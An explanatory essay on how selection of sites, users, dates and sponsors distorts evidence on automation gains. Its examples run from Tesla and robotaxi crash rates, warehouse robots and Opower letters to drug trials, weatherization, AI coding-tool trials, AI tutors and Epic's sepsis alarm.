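Comparing miles driven with a system on and off always leaves doubt about when people chose to turn it on. Insurance researchers avoid this problem by comparing cars of the same model with and without a given feature, and counting every crash whether the driver or the system was steering. IIHS and its affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), did this for Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 and BMW Group cars from 2013 to 2017. CleanTechnica (2024) reports the Nissan results, and eDriving reports the BMW results. The claims in the table are for damage that the insured driver did to other people's property.

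| Feature | Nissan Rogue | BMW and Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Collision warning and automatic emergency braking | 8% fewer claims | 13% fewer claims |
| The above plus cruise control that keeps its distance | No further gain | 25% fewer claims |
| The above plus partial automation, which also steers | No further gain | No significant further gain |

The claims data had a serious weakness because HLDI could not separate motorway crashes from those on residential streets, where drivers would rarely use partial automation, according to Automotive Dive. Such mixing can hide a real benefit. In the road-mix example, motorway crashes are a fifth of the total. If drivers used a system for half of their motorway miles and it halved their crashes on those miles, total crashes would fall by 5%.

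*Convenience or safety system?* (2024) therefore used police-reported rear-end and lane-departure crashes per mile on motorways and similar roads. BMWs with partial automation did not have significantly lower crash rates than those with lane-departure prevention alone. Rogues with Nissan's system, ProPILOT Assist, had lower rates on these roads, but also on streets with limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would hardly ever have the system on. ProPILOT can't have prevented crashes while it was off, so the people who bought those Rogues probably drove more safely, or in safer places. The same explanation could account for the early results in a bulletin where HLDI wrote that ProPILOT was preventing crashes.

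David Harkey, the president of IIHS, called partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats" (IIHS (2024)). The evidence supports that description for the two systems studied, but they are much simpler than FSD. Drivers don't have to choose when to switch on automatic emergency braking, which may be one reason its benefit shows up so consistently. A comparable study of Teslas would need to compare all crashes of cars whose owners have FSD with all crashes of otherwise identical cars whose owners don't.

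Tesla reports that its cars with active safety features go 2.6 times as far between major crashes as those without, which means about 61% fewer major crashes per mile. In the insurance results, emergency braking and warnings cut damage claims by 8 to 13% on Nissans and BMWs. Tesla's features do more than those, and claims include many minor collisions, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the two groups of Teslas also differ in age, drivers and routes.

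### Federal investigations and raw counts

In January 2017 the government made a similar claim when NHTSA reported that Teslas' rate of airbag crashes fell by almost 40% after the company installed Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers. Researchers sued under the Freedom of Information Act to get the data. In *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim*, they concluded that the finding was not well-founded because the mileage recorded around the installation was unreliable. If some of the miles before installation are missing, the earlier crash rate comes out too high and the software appears to have lowered it.

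NHTSA has since concentrated on defects. Tesla's 2023 recall covered 2,031,220 cars because Autopilot's controls were "insufficient to prevent misuse", and by January 2026 the company had updated 2,007,492 of them, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). In 2024 the agency opened an investigation of 2.4 million Teslas after four collisions involving FSD, as InsideEVs reported. In October 2025 it opened another, covering about 2.9 million cars, into whether FSD disobeys traffic signals and stop signs. These cases don't contradict Tesla's crash rates, because cars using a system with a dangerous fault can still crash less often than cars driven without it if drivers usually catch the fault in time.

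The federal crash reports don't give a crash rate either, because they contain no mileage. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counted a record 236 crashes with Tesla's driver assistance in July 2026, four of them fatal, but FSD's daily mileage had doubled between January and late April. If it stayed at 29 million miles a day, there was one crash every 3.8 million miles in July, though the crash count includes Autopilot and the mileage may include driving abroad. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found more deaths in the federal files but noted that the redacted records reveal little. The senators write that Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts the details of such crashes. In June 2026 they asked NHTSA whether it had ever tested Tesla's safety claims and urged it to make companies report their miles and road types.

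### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, using about a dozen cars with a human safety monitor in each. It reported 14 crashes in the first eight months or so, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Fortune (2026) estimated that the cars had driven about 800,000 miles by mid-January, or one crash every 57,000 miles. According to Tesla's own safety report, the average driver goes 229,000 miles between minor collisions, so the robotaxis appeared to crash four times as often.

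Tesla did not respond to Fortune's requests for comment. It generally answers critics by saying that comparing Teslas with FSD on to Teslas with FSD off is the most direct test, and that the comparison with the US average only reinforces the result. Neither comparison covers the robotaxis, which use a modified version of FSD.

Fortune's comparison is harsh on the robotaxis because the federal reports include trivial contact that falls below Tesla's threshold for a minor collision. Waymo is a fairer benchmark because it files reports under the same order. Its driverless cars had 7.4 crashes of every severity per million miles in the IIHS study, against 17.5 for Tesla's robotaxis. Allowing for chance, Tesla's 14 crashes are consistent with a rate of about 10 to 29 per million miles, so its rate was probably higher than Waymo's even with monitors aboard. However, the 800,000 miles used to calculate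 Tesla's rate is an estimate that starts from paid miles. If the cars drove many more miles without passengers, the true rate would be lower.

Tesla began removing the monitors on January 22, 2026. Motorhead counts 24 driverless crashes over nearly 2 million miles through September, or about 12 per million. With so few crashes, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 8 to 18 per million, a range that lies just above Waymo's rate. Fifteen of the 24 crashes happened in August and September. Without monthly mileage, that increase could reflect either worse driving or a bigger fleet.

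These numbers can't establish the newsletter headline's claim that the robotaxis have become less safe than humans. IIHS judged only 17% of the crashes involving driverless Waymos serious enough that a person might report them to the police. If the same share held for Tesla, about four of the 24 crashes would qualify, or two per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 per million in the cities that IIHS studied. With so few crashes, the plausible range for Tesla's rate is about 0.6 to 5 per million, which includes the human rate.

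According to Motorhead, a remote operator was steering the car in five of Tesla's 43 robotaxi crashes since July 2025, a total that includes cars with and without monitors. Tesla reported the automated system as engaged in those five crashes. Passengers have good reason to count them, because the service needed the remote driver to get the car moving again. Someone judging the software should count them separately, and also count how often it needed remote help.

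## How the choice of sites, users and dates changes the result

Amazon chose which of its warehouses got robots, and Tesla owners choose when to switch FSD on. Because neither choice is random, the warehouses and miles with automation differ from the rest in other ways too. A short formula separates those differences from the effect of the automation.

### The gap that would have existed anyway

Let Y₁ be a site's output with the system and Y₀ its output without it. Comparing the average for sites that have the system (users) with the average for sites that don't (others) gives:

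Observed gap = [Y₁(users) − Y₀(users)] + [Y₀(users) − Y₀(others)]

The observed gap in output between users and non-users is the sum of the system's true effect on the users and selection bias. The true effect is what the users produce minus what the same sites would have produced without the system, Y₀(users). Selection bias is the difference that would have existed between the two groups if nobody had bought the system. Y₀(users) is subtracted in the first and added in the second, so it cancels, and we can't tell from the observed gap alone how much comes from each.

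Suppose a company owns 20 equally large warehouses and puts robots in five of them. The other 15 pack 100 orders per paid hour. The five with robots are newer and would have packed 110 without them, but with them they pack 126.5. Of the 26.5-order gap between the two groups, 16.5 orders come from the robots (a 15% gain over 110) and 10 from selection bias.

Selection bias can also hide a benefit. *The Experimental Ideal*, a textbook chapter by the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, uses a 2005 US survey in which people rated their health from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor). The 7,774 who had spent a night in hospital in the past year averaged 2.79, and the 90,049 who had not averaged 2.07. People go to hospital because they are ill, so their health would have been worse than other people's even if they had not gone. This difference makes hospitals appear to make people sicker.

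Even a perfect measurement of a system's effect applies only to the sites that have it, but a manager considering buying it needs to know the effect on her own site. *Unconfoundedness*, a chapter of the economist Scott Cunningham's online textbook, divides the observed gap between sites with and without the system into three parts: the average effect across all sites, the selection bias, and a term for any difference in effect between the two groups. That last term is the share of sites without the system, multiplied by the difference between its effect on the sites that have it and the effect it would have on the others.

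Suppose robots raise output by 15% at a company's five pilot warehouses but would raise it by only 3% at the other 15. The average gain across all 20 would be (5 × 15 + 15 × 3) / 20, or 6%. Removing selection bias from the pilot results would still leave a gain of 15%. That is 9 points above the average, because the other warehouses make up 75% of the total and would each gain 12 points less (0.75 × 12 = 9). The vendor's 15% is accurate for the pilots, but it is two and a half times the company's average and five times the gain at the next warehouse to get robots. If each pilot warehouse were three times as large as each of the others, the pilots would handle half the orders and the company-wide gain would be 9%.

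### How selection gets in

A vendor wants its first installation to succeed, so it looks for a well-run building with steady orders and a keen manager. Such a site would have done well anyway, and the system probably helps it more than it would help a worse one. Both effects raise the reported gain. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) gives an example from surgery. Two large trials in the 1990s tested an operation on the carotid artery in the neck, and admitted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. The trials found the operation relatively effective, and its use nearly doubled. Later research found significantly higher death rates at hospitals outside the trials, where some patients might have done better on drugs. Occasionally the bias lowers the reported gain, because an innovative company may already have made the easy improvements by other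 means.

People who volunteer to try a new tool usually expect to do well with it, so their results overstate what reluctant colleagues would achieve. But a trial can lose its most enthusiastic users, as when software developers decline to take part because they might have to work without AI. If those people gain the most, the trial understates the benefit.

The starting date matters because companies often buy equipment after a bad spell. If a warehouse normally packs 100 orders an hour but packed 90 in the quarter when it signed the contract, a return to normal looks like an 11% gain. Amazon often measures injuries from 2019, a bad year, which has the same effect. Starting from a good quarter can hide a real gain. A warehouse that starts from a record 110 and then settles at 105 appears to have got 5% worse, even though it is 5% above its normal level.

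Weak projects tend to go unreported because neither the vendor nor the manager who approved the purchase has much reason to write up a disappointment. The published average is therefore too high, though a critic who collects only failures will get one that is too low.

The end date can push the result either way. Suppose robots cut output by 10% for six months while staff learn to use them and engineers fix faults, then raise it by 10% from the seventh month on. The same project supports four different results:

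| Months in the study | Average gain |
|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | −10% |
| 1 to 12 | 0% |
| 1 to 24 | 5% |
| 7 to 24 | 10% |

A study that stops after six months understates the lasting gain, and even shows a loss instead. A study that leaves out the running-in period overstates the return on the buyer's first two years of spending. If the gain fades later because the machines wear out or the staff lose interest, stopping early also overstates the lasting gain.

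### Home energy letters: the first sites did better

It is hard to measure how the choice of sites changes a result, because it requires testing the same product properly at many sites. Allcott found such a case in Opower, a company that electricity utilities pay to send letters to their customers. Each letter compares a household's electricity use with that of its 100 nearest neighbours in similar-sized homes and suggests ways to save. At each site, the utility chose at random which households received letters, so without the letters the two groups would have used about the same amount of electricity. By February 2013, Opower had started 111 such trials, covering 8.6 million households at 58 utilities.

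Allcott had detailed records for 508,295 households at the first ten sites, and used them to predict the savings at the next 101.

| Estimate for the first year | Electricity saved |
|---|---|
| First ten sites, households with letters against those without | 1.67% |
| Later 101 sites, predicted from the first ten | 1.66 to 1.92% |
| Later 101 sites, households with letters against those without | 1.26% |

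The predictions were a third to a half too high. In a nationwide programme, that error would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

Allcott had adjusted the predictions for differences between households, much as Waymo's researchers adjust the human crash rate for where its cars drive. One version of the adjustment left the prediction unchanged, and the other made it worse. Homes with electric heating had saved more at the first ten sites, and they were more common at the later sites (28% against 12%), so the formula gave a higher forecast while actual savings fell.

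Sites that started a year later saved 0.17 percentage points less on average, mostly for reasons that household records did not capture. Utilities in richer, more environmentally minded areas signed up sooner, and their customers responded more. Investor-owned utilities mostly waited for proof that the letters worked, and their customers responded less. Many utilities also began with their heaviest users, who had more to save, and added lighter users later. The utility characteristics that Allcott could measure explained just under a third of the decline.

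Opower's founders began with personal contacts and cold calls, and talked to between 50 and 100 utilities to find the first ten. Neither side knew in advance where the letters would work best, so hardly any of this early selection was a deliberate search for good results. A vendor can therefore end up with unusually favorable first sites without trying to.

Allcott also estimated the savings without using the random assignment. Comparing electricity use at the first ten sites before and after the letters, adjusted for weather, gives savings of 2.92%, three quarters more than the true 1.67%. Adding a comparison with other utilities in the same state gives 2.88%, which is only slightly closer. Both errors are larger than the error from generalizing from the first ten sites. The sensible lesson, drawn in a commentary on the World Bank's blog, is that researchers should keep running trials but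 take the choice of sites more seriously.

We can't use Opower's figures to estimate how much results from the first robotic warehouses or automated terminals overstate the gains at later ones. Opower's letters were nearly identical everywhere, whereas a robot system depends on the building, the goods and the staff. Results therefore probably vary more between sites for automation, so the first sites could be a worse guide to later ones.

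### When the maker pays for the trial

Medicine has the most evidence on how a study's funding relates to its results. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) reviews 75 papers that compare industry-sponsored drug and device studies with those funded in other ways. Sponsored studies reported favourable results 1.27 times as often (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. If half of the other studies reported favourable results, about 64% of the sponsored ones would.

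The two kinds of study did equally well on most standard checks, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, so sloppy methods do not explain the difference. Sponsored studies did better at blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment, but their conclusions matched their results less often. Cochrane rates the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low.

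*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares trials of exactly the same drugs with different sponsors, so differences in their results can't be explained by companies honestly choosing to fund only trials of drugs that work. The drug company Wyeth was the sole funder of 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Prozac, made by Eli Lilly. Effexor came out ahead in 12 of them, but in only one of the three trials with other funding.

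Oostrom found that, across antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its maker was involved in the trial than when the same drug was tested against the same competitors without its maker. Its average advantage rose from 0.35 to 0.52 standard deviations. Oostrom also found that companies test better drugs and choose weaker rivals for them. Simple comparisons of sponsored and independent trials, such as those Cochrane reviewed, therefore mix the sponsor's influence with real differences between drugs.

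Most of the sponsors' 49% advantage came from some trials going unpublished. It shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials to the data. She found no sign that sponsors picked different doses, patients or trial lengths to favour their products, though they may have made choices that are missing from the records. The published average can therefore be wrong even if every published trial was run honestly.

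From 2005, leading medical journals refused to publish trials that researchers had not registered in advance. Registration makes a missing result easier to notice. The sponsor's advantage was smaller after that date, and smaller among registered trials than among unregistered ones. Other rules and habits changed in the same years, so registration may not explain the whole drop. The size of the effect applies only to psychiatric drugs, but vendors of cranes and robots face no registration rule and can drop a weak pilot more easily than a drug company can drop a trial.

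### Projected and measured savings from insulation

Sometimes the promised gain comes from a model instead of a pilot site. The US Weatherization Assistance Program insulates poor households' homes, replaces their furnaces and seals draughts for free. An auditor visits each house and enters its details into software that estimates the savings. The programme pays only for work whose projected savings at least cover its cost.

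To test the projections, Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram (2018), in *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?*, studied about 30,000 eligible households in Michigan. They could not refuse anyone the programme, so they randomly chose a quarter of the households to encourage, offering them help with the application through almost 7,000 home visits and more than 32,000 phone calls. Only about 6% of the encouraged households had their homes insulated, compared with less than 1% of the rest.

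That difference of five percentage points is enough to measure the savings. If energy use in the encouraged group falls by 1% on average, and only an extra 5% of its households have had the work done, those households must have cut their use by about 20% on average. The method assumes that a visit or phone call doesn't reduce energy use by itself. Fowlie and colleagues checked the encouraged households that never had the work done, and found no change in their energy use.

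| Per household, per year | Projected | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Energy saved (million British thermal units) | 56 | 17 |
| Saving on bills | $653 | $232 |

The households cut their energy use by about 20%, but this was only 30% of the saving that the software had projected. Over an average life of 16 years, the savings were worth about $2,350, roughly half of the $4,585 that the work cost.

A survey of indoor temperatures found a difference of only 0.65 degrees Fahrenheit, small enough to be chance, so there is little evidence that people used the cheaper heat to keep their homes warmer. Part of the error arose because the software overestimated the homes' gas use before the work by more than 25%. This is similar to the low-point problem, except that the wrong baseline came from a model. It would inflate the projected savings by only about a quarter, but the projection was more than three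 times too high. Christensen, Francisco and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing the Wedge between Projected and Realized Returns in Energy Efficiency Programs*, attribute up to 41% of a similar shortfall in Illinois to bias in the engineering models, mainly in their estimates for wall insulation.

The study drew objections as soon as a draft appeared in 2015. The Department of Energy (2015), which runs the programme, cited two national evaluations by its own Oak Ridge laboratory, in which energy savings were 1.4 times the costs. ACEEE, a group that promotes energy efficiency, objected that results from one programme in parts of one state could not be generalised to all efficiency work. This objection is fair, because the choice of sites can affect the results of independent studies too. Fowlie and colleagues reply that other programmes have also fallen short, including one in Wisconsin where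 gas savings were 29% of the forecast.

The environmental group NRDC objected in *Two weeks on, a "WAP-up" on that E2e weatherization study* that the programme also pays for repairs and safety, and that the software is meant to rank investments, not to measure savings. The point about repairs has some force, because about a fifth of the programme's average spending goes on repairs and safety, and without it the savings would cover about 64% of the cost. Also using the programme's own 3% discount rate, instead of the 6% used to calculate the $2,350, would raise that to about 80%. The point about ranking is weaker, because the software's projections decide which work passes the programme's cost test.

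Fowlie and colleagues also compared insulated homes with those of people who had applied but not yet had the work done. That comparison gave savings of 8 to 10%, about half the 20% from the lottery. Observable differences between the households explained about 30% of the disagreement, and errors in the agencies' records may explain more. Without a lottery, the savings from insulation were underestimated, whereas those from Opower's letters were overestimated.

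In the same data, savings stayed roughly constant after the work was finished, with no running-in period. Insulation needs no staff training or software adjustment, so this is weak evidence about ports, where managers expect new systems to take months or years to settle.

### What a lottery repairs and what it leaves

If the company with 20 warehouses chose the first five sites for robot systems at random, newer buildings would be no more likely to get them than older ones. This would remove selection bias on average, though any single draw could still be unrepresentative. In the example, five warehouses would gain 15% and the other 15 would gain 3%, for a true average of 6%. About 73% of possible draws include one or two high-gain warehouses, and the five chosen sites then average 5.4% or 7.8%, close to the true figure. Only one of the 15,504 possible draws gives 15%. But about one in five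 includes no high-gain warehouse and gives 3%, so the result of a small random pilot can still be far from the true average.

Opower randomly assigned households within each site, but nobody chose the sites at random. Evaluators can rarely do so. When researchers studied a US job-training programme, they approached 200 sites and only 16 agreed to take part. Allcott tested how the choice of sites affects the result by using some of Opower's 111 sites to predict the average of all of them. Randomly chosen sites predicted it better than the same number of sites taken in the order they had started. The error from the earliest sites came close to the error from random ones only when the sample included all but the last 10 to 30 sites.

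People can still drop out after a lottery, as the struggling pupils did in the reading trial. Fowlie and colleagues avoided the resulting bias by comparing all the households they had encouraged with all those they had not, whether or not they had the work done.

Choosing sites by lottery doesn't help when one site's gain is another's loss. Suppose two warehouses each pack 100 orders an hour, and the company moves five of those orders an hour from the unautomated warehouse to the one with robots. The automated warehouse now packs 105 and the other 95, a gap of almost 11%, although the company packs no more than before. Cargo moving between terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach could distort a comparison there in the same way. A lottery also doesn't control what the seller counts, when the study ends or whether anyone publishes the result.

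A staggered rollout is easier for companies to accept because every site eventually gets the system. Choosing the order at random also stops managers from sending robots first to the sites where they expect growth. But once the last site has its robots, there are no sites left to compare with, so the study provides little evidence about gains that take years to appear. Comparing late sites with early ones doesn't solve this. If an early site is still improving by 5% as its staff learn, and a late site gains 8% when its robots arrive, the late site appears to gain less than 3%. Keeping a few sites without the system for longer would avoid that error, but a company that believes the promised gain will see each of those sites as lost money.

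## AI tools: advertised speed and accuracy against outside trials

AI tools are easier to test in randomized trials than cranes or warehouse robots, because a researcher can let a programmer use a tool for one task and forbid it for the next. Researchers have run such trials in software companies, schools and hospitals, and the results range from large gains to losses.

### Copilot's 56%

GitHub Copilot, which suggests code while a programmer types, went on general release in June 2022. That year researchers from GitHub, its parent company Microsoft, and MIT asked 95 developers to write the same basic web server as quickly as they could. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reported that those with Copilot finished 55.8% faster. GitHub built on that number in *Sea Change in Software Development* (2023), which describes a "large and growing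 benefit" and counts the 30% of suggestions that users accept as real productivity gains. But the acceptance rate is a poor measure of output, because a programmer can accept a suggestion and then spend ten minutes repairing it.

The 55.8% figure is the reduction in completion time. Developers with Copilot took an average of 71 minutes and those without it took 161, so the Copilot group worked about 2.3 times as fast. The task suited the tool because developers started from an empty file, worked without colleagues, and wrote a program similar to many already on the internet.

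Trials inside companies found smaller gains. *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025) reports that Copilot users in a six-week experiment at ANZ Bank completed tasks 42% faster than a control group. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024) estimates a gain of about 21%, with a wide margin of error, from Google's test of AI tools on 96 of its engineers. The largest set of trials, by Cui and colleagues, gave Copilot to randomly chosen developers among 4,867 at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. Developers with access completed 26% more tasks, and the less experienced gained most, according to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026). *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) adds that senior developers who knew their codebase sped up little or not at all.

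GitHub's figure, a 55.8% cut in time, is equivalent to completing 126% more tasks in the same hours. Cui and colleagues found a gain of 26%, so the fall is larger than the rough halving reported in *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of this research.

Both results can be right, because programmers also read code, attend meetings and wait for reviews. If coding of that kind fills 37% of the working week, a tool that cuts coding time by 55.8% would raise total output by 26%. GitHub's claim was accurate for the task it tested, but an employer who applied it to a whole department's output would have expected a gain almost five times too large.

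### Developers who thought they were faster

METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial on more demanding work, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their own open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks they already planned to do, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

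Tasks randomly assigned to allow AI took 19% longer than those without it. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

The slowdown result is dated, because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are several generations old. It was also imprecise, since with so few people the plausible range ran from 2% to 39% slower. The wrong guesses matter more, because much of the evidence on AI and productivity comes from asking people. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers in late 2025, and they reported a 50% boost, according to O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck*. In a survey by METR (2026), people estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR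 doubts that the true gains are as large as people reported.

### The trial that lost its control group

METR started a second trial in August 2025, when many developers had moved to coding agents, which take an instruction and then read files, write code and run tests by themselves. METR (2026) collected more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero.

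METR calls this result unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join, and 30 to 50% of those who joined said they held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One said he avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 10% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four. Across all ten, AI would save 30%. If she withholds the four, only the other six are randomly assigned to be done with or without AI, and the trial measures a saving of 10%. Random assignment can't correct for this, because it only makes the comparison fair for the tasks she submits.

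Some developers also failed to finish tasks they were randomly assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they abandoned the longest tasks, the average time without AI was too short and AI looked worse than it was. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. The first trial had a milder version of this selection problem. One participant recalled in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* holding back important or daunting tasks for fear of having to do them without AI.

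METR concludes that its figures are probably a lower bound. That is likely, but it assumes that the developers judged correctly which tasks AI would speed up, and in the first trial developers misjudged AI's overall effect by about 40 percentage points. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside reanalysis, filled in the missing tasks and developers with deliberately generous guesses and estimated a speed-up of about 20%. Even that estimate may miss developers who run several agents at once, because they work on something else while they wait and can't say how long each task took.

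METR has also tried to measure time savings without a control group. For *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a researcher took 5,305 transcripts of seven colleagues working with Claude Code in January 2026, and an AI model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The seven appeared to work between 1.5 and 13 times as fast. The researcher treats this as a soft upper bound and believes the true gain is substantially lower. One reason to agree is that people with an agent do small jobs they would otherwise have skipped, and the method counts all the hours those jobs would have taken as time saved.

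### Agents at two companies

The newest evidence on agents comes from company records, not randomized trials. The usual measure is the pull request, a set of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to review before it is added to the shared code.

Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied Microsoft engineers who were using Claude Code or Microsoft's own Copilot CLI in the second week of January 2026. From the records of engineers who never used either, they estimated how many pull requests the adopters would have completed without the tools. Over the next four months, the adopters completed 24% more than this estimate, with a plausible range of 15 to 34%. When the researchers reran the analysis as if the tools had arrived the previous October, they found no effect, which suggests that the method doesn't produce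 false gains. The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a drop that chance could explain.

Engineers chose whether to adopt Copilot CLI, and those who already submitted the most code were the most likely to try it. The method adjusts for that existing difference in output, but not for engineers who adopted the tool because they expected a busy spring. Everyone at Microsoft had also had Copilot in their code editor for years, so the 24% is the gain from adding an agent to older AI tools and is weak evidence of the gain from AI as a whole.

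The three researchers work for Microsoft and state this as a limitation. It matters most for their comparison of Copilot CLI, which Microsoft owns, with Claude Code. Engineers completed 25% more pull requests in weeks when they used Copilot CLI, and 11% more in weeks when they used Claude Code. Nobody assigned the tools at random, and only certain divisions and individuals had Claude Code, so the difference may come from the teams or their work.

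The other study is more independent, because the company gave its records to outside researchers and took no part in the analysis. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

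The company could therefore truthfully announce that it had met its target. To estimate AI's share, He and colleagues compared each developer's change with that of coworkers whose AI use didn't change in the same months, and got a factor of 1.46. The remaining factor of 1.43 covers whatever changed for everybody at once, which may include some AI, such as the software that began reviewing everyone's code. Their estimate also varies with the method. The simplest puts the average increase when a developer adopts AI at 42%, while two stricter ones give 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think the stricter methods understate a gain that grows with use.

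The gains varied widely. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code projects created since 2022. In older projects the increase was only 12%, which could be due to chance. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and the lightest gained nothing, though productive people may simply use the tools more. The researchers consider the company, which did not limit spending on AI tools, closer to a best case than a typical one.

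The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, even though a public target can encourage people to split their work into smaller pieces. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to check. The target didn't count reviews, and the share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with a written comment from a human fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took over the reviews that humans no longer did. Developers didn't have to reverse more changes than before, which is reassuring, but weaknesses in code can take longer than a few months to appear.

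The table puts the main results in one unit, the change in output for the same working time.

| Study | Tools | What it measured | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Copilot, 2022 | One set task | +126% |
| Cui and colleagues | Copilot | Completed tasks at three companies | +26% |
| Becker and colleagues | Early 2025 | Developers' own tasks | −16% |
| METR, returning developers | Late 2025 | Developers' own tasks | +22% |
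| METR, new developers | Late 2025 | Developers' own tasks | +4% |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Agents, 2026 | Merged pull requests, no lottery | +24% |
| He and colleagues | Mostly agents, 2025–26 | Pull requests, no lottery | +46% |

Both studies of recent agents found a substantial gain, but neither used random assignment, and they counted pull requests rather than measuring the value of the code.

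### Three tutoring trials

Three randomised trials of AI tutors appeared within five months in 2026 and had conflicting results on whether the tutors help. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* tested the company's own Gemini tutor. Teachers led the sessions for eight weeks, and maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of a group of 100 to about 60th from the bottom. Stronger pupils gained most.

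In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used the practice website Khan Academy with an AI tutor. Scores rose slightly, about as much as they do with Khan Academy alone, and pupils seldom used the tutor. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, Liu and colleagues compared sections of the same courses taught by 30 instructors at an American university. Students with access to a tutor finished with grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than those without, which would move the middle student down to about the 36th percentile.

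Supervision could explain most of the gap between the Sierra Leone and Tennessee results. The Tennessee average covers everyone who could have used the tutor, including pupils who didn't. If the tutor raised its users' scores by 0.26 and one pupil in ten used it, the average gain would be only 0.026, too small for most trials to detect. When a teacher runs the session, the whole class uses the tutor. The Tennessee result is therefore good evidence of what a school gains by making a tutor available and leaving pupils to use it on their own, but weak evidence of how well the tutor teaches.

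University grades fell, so access to the tutor must have displaced something that worked better. Low use can't explain the fall, since a tutor that students ignore should have no effect. Students may have asked for answers instead of working through problems, which a teacher in the room could have prevented. This is a guess, because the trials also differ in pupils' age, country, software, length and test. To isolate the effect of supervision, researchers would have to give every class the same tutor and randomly assign some classes to teacher-led sessions.

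Google DeepMind also had a stake in its result. American studies of school programmes found effects 1.7 times as large when the developer ran or paid for the study. Dividing DeepMind's 0.26 by 1.7 would leave 0.15, which is still a useful gain from eight weeks of lessons. The company also describes 0.26 as more than a year of typical progress, but that conversion depends on how much pupils there usually learn in a year. The same gain would equal fewer months of progress in a school system where pupils learn faster.

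### A sepsis alarm and a screening trial

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic, whose software holds the patient records of many American hospitals, sells an alarm that scores patients' risk of sepsis. The company reported an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.83, measured as the chance that the alarm scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above one without it. An accuracy of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

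In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured an area under the ROC curve of 0.63.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |

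Epic's sepsis alarm missed two thirds of the sepsis cases. It also went off in 18% of all hospital stays, and only one alarm in eight was right. Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the alarm as a hospital should before using it. The researchers also used a different definition of sepsis from Epic's, and an alarm will do better against the definition used to build it.

The cut-off time for counting scores mattered even more. Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, also used Michigan's records. Accuracy was 0.87 when they counted scores from a patient's whole stay, 0.62 when they stopped at the moment the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and close to chance when they counted only scores from before doctors ordered a blood culture. Much of the apparent accuracy came from data that existed because doctors already suspected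 sepsis, and by then an alarm adds little.

STAT, a medical news site, reported in 2022 that Epic had overhauled its sepsis alarm, adopted a more widely accepted definition of the condition, and begun advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients. Local training should narrow the gap between the accuracy Epic reports and the accuracy a hospital measures, but it also gives each hospital a slightly different alarm, so one hospital's accuracy is a poor guide to another's.

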